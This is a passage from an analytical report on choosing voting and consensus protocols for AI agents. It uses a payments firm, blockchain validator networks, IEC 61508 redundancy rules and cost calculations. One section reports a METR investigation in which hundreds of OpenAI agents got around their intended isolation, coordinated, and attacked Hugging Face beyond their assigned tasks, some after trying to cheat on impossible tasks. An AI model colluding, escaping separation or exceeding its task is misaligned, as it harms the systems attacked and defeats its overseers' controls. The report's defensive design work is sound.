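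GenLayer bases its design on the Condorcet jury theorem and expects validators to run different models. Their errors may still not be independent, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Competition between validators could also reduce the variety of models. One aim of GenLayer's Bradbury test network is to find out which model works best for each contract. If all the operators switched to that model, the panel as a whole might become more likely to err, even as each validator became more accurate.

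The contract must also define which answers count as equivalent. In GenLayer's insurance example, "there is a hurricane" and "a hurricane is making landfall" could count as the same answer. If the policy pays only for landfall, that rule could trigger a payment for a storm that never reached the coast, even though the validators applied it correctly.

GenLayer has not yet shown how well this works with real money at stake. Its roadmap from around the turn of 2026 describes only test networks, with final security audits still to come before the main launch. Some projects were already using GenLayer in production, but through a centralised simulation of the network, so they depended on whoever ran the simulation. According to GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury*, validators had used subsidised models from partner companies until the Bradbury test network. All this information comes from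 GenLayer, and there seem to be no independent measurements of its accuracy.

Gensyn, another blockchain project, relies on repeatable results instead of a vote. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, which contains the project's own description, says Gensyn's software makes a model produce exactly the same output on any supported hardware. Each decision comes with a receipt that lets anyone rerun the model and check the output.

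This would help the payments firm and its partner if they agreed on a model and on the evidence it should read. Neither could then misreport the model's answer without the other finding out. But if the model's answer was wrong, every rerun would reproduce it. A fraudster who could run the same model in advance could also try different versions of a false claim until one succeeded.

### Agents that turn together

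All these systems assume that only a limited number of participants will misbehave at the same time. In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The incident gives reason to doubt the assumption when the agents come from one developer.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended them to work in isolation. About 700 of them (58%) went on to take part in the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

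These figures are approximate because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data missed a small part of the activity. The 58% covers only the agents that communicated. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, so those that joined the attack were at most 3.5% of the total. Many of the agents that found the message board had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. The incident therefore doesn't establish that contact alone led them to join the attack, or that 58% of any other group would do the same.

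The agents weren't voting on anything, but if they had been, the 700 hostile agents would have outvoted the other 500 under a simple majority rule. A two-thirds rule would require 800 votes, so the hostile agents could not pass a decision alone, but they could block every decision the others wanted. No threshold solves this, because the 700 could also reach any quorum that the 500 could reach by themselves.

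Adding more agents from the same source would not necessarily have improved the ratio. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, so using different models from one developer was not enough to stop them from misbehaving together. A firm cannot count on such agents to misbehave one at a time, just as it cannot with agents that all read the same poisoned request.

For the large transfer, the payments firm could set a spending limit in a system the agents cannot change, so the limit holds however they vote. The firm would have to test that separation, because OpenAI also meant to keep its agents apart, but they got around the separation through a shared software service.

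## Rules for choosing a protocol by risk

A spending limit caps what the payments firm can lose, but the firm still has to decide which requests one agent may settle, which need a group and which need a person. Safety engineers have had written rules for a similar choice for more than twenty years. The rules for AI agents are newer and less specific, and few are based on tests.

### Redundancy rules in industrial safety

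IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. A designer assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, 4 being the strictest. The level determines the minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous failures a group of components can have and still perform the safety function.

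The minimum also depends on the component's safe failure fraction and on how well engineers understand the component. The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that are either harmless or caught by the component's own diagnostics. A component is type A if it has well-defined failure modes, fully predictable behaviour when faulty, and enough reliable failure data. Otherwise it is type B. The minimums below come from the standard's requirements, as reproduced in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*.

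| Safe failure fraction | SIL 2, type A | SIL 2, type B | SIL 3, type A | SIL 3, type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 1 failure | 2 failures | 2 failures | Not possible with 2 |
| 60% to 90% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% to 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 99% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one example, a smart sensor is type B and has a safe failure fraction of 85%, so a SIL 2 function must tolerate one dangerous failure. The designer can install two sensors, either of which can shut the plant down, or three sensors that shut it down when two agree. The pair works like a veto and needs one sensor fewer, but a single false alarm stops the plant.

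The standard's closest equivalent to task novelty is its distinction between types A and B. A language-model agent would be type B, since nobody can list all the ways it might fail. The standard requires more redundancy for type B components even if the calculated failure probability looks low enough. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, explain that engineers might distrust this calculation because it covers only random hardware failures, usually leaves out software, and relies on uncertain data.

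A firm can copy this caution, but extra redundancy is often the wrong remedy for agents. Redundancy protects against random failures, but a systematic failure, such as a mistake that all the agents share, persists until somebody changes the design. Even in redundant hardware, according to Lundteigen and Rausand, common-cause failures often contribute more to system failure than single failures do. For a poorly understood task, the firm should therefore set up a better external check before adding more copies of the same agent.

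The evidence behind the standard's numbers is unclear. Lundteigen and Rausand ask what the relationship between levels and fault tolerance is based on, and whether such rules could give false comfort. They still consider the constraints useful for preserving good practice.

Designers can also manipulate the classification. Suppose a component has five safe failures and five undetected dangerous ones per million hours, which gives a safe failure fraction of 50%. If its maker adds three more safe failures, such as false alarms, the fraction rises to 62% and the component needs less redundancy, although it fails dangerously as often as before. Lundteigen and Rausand point out this loophole and doubt it was intended. Manufacturers have a financial incentive to reach the higher class. According to PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for the refining industry, a SIL 3 function needs three valves if the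 fraction is below 60% and only two otherwise, so manufacturers have always tried to prove the higher figure.

### Rules for AI systems

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act doesn't specify how much redundancy a system needs. Article 14(5) does set a minimum for remote biometric identification, where the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

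Article 14(5) sets a fixed protocol for one type of use, requiring two people to agree whatever the system's measured error rate. This requirement reflects legislators' judgment about the harm of a false match. However, two people looking at the same misleading photograph could still make the same mistake.

Neither article applies yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection, so the payments firm's three decisions probably fall outside both articles.

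Reid and colleagues grade deployments by the weakest governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. In open environments, nobody has authority over all participants. The tier largely determines who can control a vote collector. The refund and the access request normally belong in the singular tier, and the transfer belongs in the federated tier if the companies have agreed on rules.

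The framework deliberately doesn't prescribe controls for each tier. Its nearest equivalent to a selection rule is a triage rule for human review. An automated policy may handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. The rule uses risk and novelty but sets no thresholds and doesn't account for the share of agents that may be hostile. Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate their confidence, so the rule also needs confidence estimates that don't come from the agents. The proposal draws on research into human oversight, not on a trial of the rule.

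*Consensus Protocols Architecture*, the documentation for the open-source package nexus-agents, gives more specific rules. One table assigns a simple majority to quick, non-critical decisions, a supermajority to important but reversible ones, and unanimity to critical, irreversible ones. A second table assigns irreversible decisions to a supermajority plus a check against written principles. One agent could therefore block an irreversible action under the first table but not necessarily under the second. The documentation reports no test of either table.

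Some of its settings would also surprise a developer who relied on them:

- **Supermajority.** The threshold is 67%. Two approvals out of three are only 66.7%, so a group of three needs unanimity, and the distinction between a reversible and an irreversible decision disappears.
- **Quorum.** The formula gives a quorum of three for groups of five or six. In a group of six, two separate sets of three could reach opposite decisions even if every agent were honest. Without a trusted collector, both groups need a quorum of four.
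- **Byzantine tolerance.** The documentation recommends Aegean for this purpose, although Aegean tolerates only fail-stop faults.
- **Automatic selection.** The selector relies on the gains of 13.2 and 2.8 points that Kaesberg and colleagues measured with a small model. Both gains shrank sharply with a larger one.

### Objections that do not block everything

The Santander experiment by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz also tried something between unanimity, which had accepted none of the six technical proposals, and averaging, which had accepted all six. The researchers asked the six reviewing modules to design a protocol that would accept more than unanimity did without reducing every opinion to one score. The result had five parts:

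1. Reject a proposal if another one scores at least as well with every module and better with at least one.
2. Reject a proposal if any module scores it too far below that module's favourite.
3. Discuss the remaining proposals for a limited number of rounds, and require less support in later rounds.
4. Count an objection only if it identifies a concrete flaw that others can check. The proposal cannot pass until the objecting module withdraws the objection or accepts a written rebuttal.
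5. Reject the proposal if no round ends in acceptance.

This protocol accepted two proposals. The modules then suggested new settings for some of the limits, five of the six approved the change, and the number of accepted proposals rose to three. The paper describes this as a 50% increase, but the difference is one proposal in one run.

The count also doesn't show whether the decisions improved, because nobody established which proposals deserved to pass. The researchers didn't include any hostile modules, which could use the fourth part as a veto by raising a specific objection and rejecting every rebuttal. A firm that adopts the idea should let a person or a program decide whether an objection stands.

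The first two parts have no effect when a request arrives alone, because there is nothing to compare it with. Requiring specific objections is the most useful idea for the payments firm, because a reviewer can check a claim such as "this role can also delete backups".

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz suggest near-unanimity for safety-critical work, averaging where rejecting good options is a serious drawback, and an intermediate protocol for regulated finance. This is a reasonable inference from the trade-off they observed, but they didn't test the protocols in those three settings.

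### Comparing cost with expected loss

None of these rules weighs the cost of a protocol against the losses it prevents. A firm can do so by estimating

total cost = running cost + cost of delay + (probability of failure × damage)

for each protocol and choosing the lowest total. The following example uses invented figures. Each model call costs 5 cents, and the probability of a wrong result is 4.96% for one agent, 1.06% for five and 1.01% for seven, as in the earlier example of a common cause. An intruder takes over the trusted collector once in 100,000 decisions, and Byzantine-tolerant consensus removes that risk for another 10 cents. Delay costs nothing.

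| Change of protocol | Extra cost per decision | Fall in probability of failure | Worthwhile if damage exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent to five | 20 cents | 3.9 percentage points | About $5 |
| Five agents to seven | 10 cents | 0.052 points | About $194 |
| Trusted collector to Byzantine-tolerant consensus | 10 cents | 0.001 points | $10,000 |

Each threshold is the extra cost divided by the fall in probability. Going from five agents to seven requires almost forty times as much at stake as going from one to five, because most of the remaining errors come from the common cause. The same 10 cents could be better spent on an external check. If the check caught nine in ten of the shared mistakes, it would lower the probability of failure by about 0.9 percentage points and be worthwhile when more than about $11 is at stake.

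These thresholds assume that every mistake causes the full damage. In a payments firm, the main loss comes from approving a fraudulent request. If only one request in ten is fraudulent and wrongly refusing an honest one costs nothing, extra agents save a tenth as much, and the first two thresholds rise to about $51 and $1,940. In practice, wrong refusals also cost money, so the firm should estimate both kinds of mistake separately.

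The Byzantine threshold is even more sensitive to its assumptions. It would rise to $100,000 if an intruder took over the collector once in a million decisions, a rate few firms could measure.

The rule also treats a certain loss of $10,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equally bad, although the second might bankrupt a small firm. Errors in the estimated failure rate matter most when the damage is large. A test on 500 bad requests with no failures still allows for a failure rate of up to 0.6%, which at $1 million of damage means an expected loss of up to $6,000 per bad request. For its most damaging actions, a firm should therefore follow IEC 61508's example and set a minimum level of protection that no calculation can lower.

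### Six questions

Before a firm can compare the costs of protocols, it needs to decide which ones to include. The six questions below are a proposed way to decide. Nobody has tested the sequence as a whole, but some steps have stronger support than others.

| Question | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can an external check settle the decision? | If it can, use one agent and the check. If it can settle only part of the decision, keep it and continue. | Proof that votes alone cannot rule out a shared mistake |
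| 2. Who controls the collector? | If everyone affected trusts whoever runs it, let it count the votes. Otherwise, look for a neutral third party or do without a collector. | Proof, given that the trust is justified |
| 3. Can participants equivocate? | If they rely on one another's messages and the network may delay those messages, use Byzantine-tolerant consensus with at least 3f + 1 participants. | Proof |
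| 4. Are honest agents' errors correlated? | If they are, improve the check or use different models before adding voters. | Measurements on benchmark questions |
| 5. Does the task lie outside the tested cases? | If it does, let agents raise objections but leave approval to a person. | Judgment, with little direct evidence |
| 6. Can the firm undo the action? | If it can, act and correct mistakes later. If it can't, wait for every check and limit the possible damage first. | Judgment |

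The question about an external check comes first because a good check can make the other questions unnecessary. The answers about the collector and equivocation determine whether the firm needs a consensus protocol. Correlation and novelty determine how much the firm can rely on a vote.

The answer to the last question can also change the estimate of damage. A delayed payment that the firm can cancel for 24 hours puts less money at risk than an immediate one, so the firm may be able to use a simpler protocol. The delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice the mistake in time.

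### Answers for the payments firm

For a 20-dollar refund, a rule engine can check that the order exists, that the customer paid, and that the firm hasn't already refunded the money. It can't check whether the parcel arrived damaged. The firm runs the collector itself, the task is familiar, and the loss is small.

One agent's expected loss is still 40 cents per request. Suppose the rule engine costs 1 cent and catches half of the wrong approvals, and that using five agents reduces wrong approvals by the same proportion as in the example above.

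| Protocol | Running cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 5.0 cents | 40.0 cents | 45.0 cents |
| Five agents, majority vote | 25.0 cents | 8.5 cents | 33.5 cents |
| One agent and rule engine | 6.0 cents | 20.0 cents | 26.0 cents |
| Five agents and rule engine | 26.0 cents | 4.3 cents | 30.3 cents |

One agent with a rule engine costs the least. If the engine caught fewer than about 36% of the wrong approvals, adding the other four agents would pay for itself. The firm should also limit how much each customer can receive without review, since someone who finds a lie that works can repeat it.

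For the unusual access request, a rule engine can fetch the account's current rights from the system that enforces them and reject anything outside the firm's policy. It can't decide whether the account needs the additional rights. The firm controls the collector, so Byzantine-tolerant consensus would add nothing useful. The agents' errors may be correlated, and the firm doesn't know how often they err on such a request.

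The firm should therefore have a person approve the request. Two or three agents from different developers can check for specific problems first, but they shouldn't be able to grant the rights themselves. If hidden instructions in the request stop all the agents from reporting problems, a person still has to approve it.

The firm doesn't need to know its agents' exact error rate to justify a human review. If a review costs $50 and a wrong approval could cause $500,000 of damage, the review is worthwhile as long as it lowers the probability of a wrong approval by at least one in 10,000. For an unfamiliar request, the firm has no evidence that the agents' error rate is already too low for a review to reduce it by that much.

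Delay may change whether a review is worthwhile. If engineers need the access to end an outage that costs $200 a minute, a 15-minute review adds $3,000 in outage costs and must lower the probability by about 0.6 percentage points to justify the wait. The firm could instead grant the narrowest useful rights for a few minutes and review their use afterwards. This leaves less time for damage, but the expiry of the rights doesn't undo what the account has already done.

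For the transfer between companies, each company can check the amount and account details against the signed contract and require a person's approval. Neither company should control the final count. The simplest solution is a bank or escrow service that pays only after it receives matching signed orders from both companies. Either company can refuse, which is appropriate when the transfer needs its consent.

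If the companies can't agree on a third party, they need Byzantine-tolerant consensus among at least four organisations, each with fewer than a third of the machines. The 10 cents in the earlier example would cover only the running cost of such a network. Suppose the network has other costs of $100,000 a year and handles 1,000 transfers a year, which adds $100 per transfer. If the alternative is an escrow service that fails once in 100,000 transfers, the network is worthwhile only for transfers above about $10 million. If the service fails once in 1,000, the threshold falls to about $100,000.

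For a single transfer of $1 million, an escrow service with the lower failure rate would be cheaper. The network makes more sense for companies that regularly exchange large sums and have no third party they all trust.

### When the firm misjudges its inputs

A small mistake in estimating the fraction of adversarial agents can change which protocol costs least. Suppose seven agents approve or reject requests by majority vote, each honest agent errs independently 5% of the time, and a wrong result costs $1,000. The firm can add a human review for $15, and the reviewer catches nine in ten wrong results.

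| Hostile agents among seven | Expected loss without review | Loss that review prevents | Is the review worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.19 | $0.17 | No |
| 1 | $2.23 | $2.01 | No |
| 2 | $22.59 | $20.33 | Yes |
| 3 | $185.49 | $166.94 | Yes |

Each additional hostile agent increases the expected loss about tenfold. A firm that plans for one hostile agent would skip the review, which would be a mistake if there were two.

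The burden of planning for too many faults depends on what the firm has to add. To tolerate two compromised programs instead of one, PBFT needs three more machines and 60 more short messages, but no more model calls. With a trusted collector, the firm needs two more agents to tolerate another hostile one, which adds 10 cents per decision in this example. A network between companies may need three more independent organisations, which can be much harder to recruit.

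An attacker can also distort the fraction by creating many identities, known as a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 agents per owner. A firm that counts agents from outside should group them by owner, because an owner with 88 agents could otherwise outvote 87 people with one each.

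A firm that mistakes an unfamiliar request for a familiar one may also skip a review it needs. Suppose an unfamiliar type of request raises the common-cause error rate from 1% to 10%, while separate errors stay at 4%. Going from one agent to five is still worthwhile when more than about $5 or $6 is at stake, so the best number of agents hardly changes. But the error rate of the five rises from 1.06% to about 10.05%. With $1,000 at stake, the same $15 review would prevent a loss of about $9.50 on a familiar request and $90 on an unfamiliar one, so it is worth buying only for the unfamiliar request.

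A human reviewer may also do worse on unfamiliar tasks, so the assumption that the reviewer catches nine in ten mistakes would need its own test.

### A fixed protocol or one that adapts

A firm could use one strict protocol for everything and avoid classifying requests. This is easier to test and audit, and staff get regular practice with it. The evidence for adaptive choice is also weak. Tuan's routing table did no better than a single agent in the two task classes with complete results, and one simple rule for automatic switching was slower than the best fixed protocol.

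The strongest argument for adapting the protocol to risk is that checking every request strictly is expensive. Suppose the firm handles 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 could each cause $10,000 of damage. At $15 per review, checking every request would cost $150,000 a day, while checking only those 100 would cost $1,500. If each review took three minutes, checking everything would also take 500 hours a day.

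Reviewers under that much pressure may stop looking carefully. Reid and colleagues describe how people come to trust automated outputs too much and approve repeated requests by reflex. They recommend capping each reviewer's workload and inserting known mistakes to measure how many the reviewer catches. A strict protocol that overwhelms its reviewers could catch fewer serious mistakes than a selective one.

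But a selective protocol gives attackers a reason to disguise dangerous requests as harmless ones. In this example, selective review saves $148,500 a day, which is less than the cost of fifteen successful $10,000 frauds. An attacker who learns how the firm classifies requests can use that knowledge repeatedly.

An attacker who wants $10,000 can get it without deceiving the classifier, by submitting 500 refund claims of $20 each, all correctly classed as small. If the firm limits unreviewed refunds to $100 per customer, the same fraud needs 100 customer accounts. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the firm can recognise accounts with the same owner.

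A firm can also misclassify a system by honest mistake. Reid and colleagues warn that a firm may place a customer service system in the singular tier because it expects to deal with people. If a customer sends an AI agent instead, the system includes an agent the firm doesn't govern. The refund process may then need the defences of an open environment, even though nobody at the firm has changed it.

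A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum protocol for each type of action and allow automatic assessment to make it stricter but not looser. The minimum should depend on facts that ordinary code can read from the action, such as the amount, the recipient, the access rights and whether the firm can cancel it. A requester's description or an agent's risk score could trigger a review but never remove one. An attacker could still cause unnecessary reviews, so the firm would need to limit how many requests one customer can send to a human reviewer.

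The agents should not be able to lower the minimum either. In the Santander experiment, four of the six modules could approve a change to the protocol if it also passed external checks. Those checks required records, a definite end to each decision and a way to reverse the change, but the paper lists no minimum level of support that later versions had to keep. If hostile agents gained enough votes in such a system, they could relax the rule and then use it to approve the transfer.
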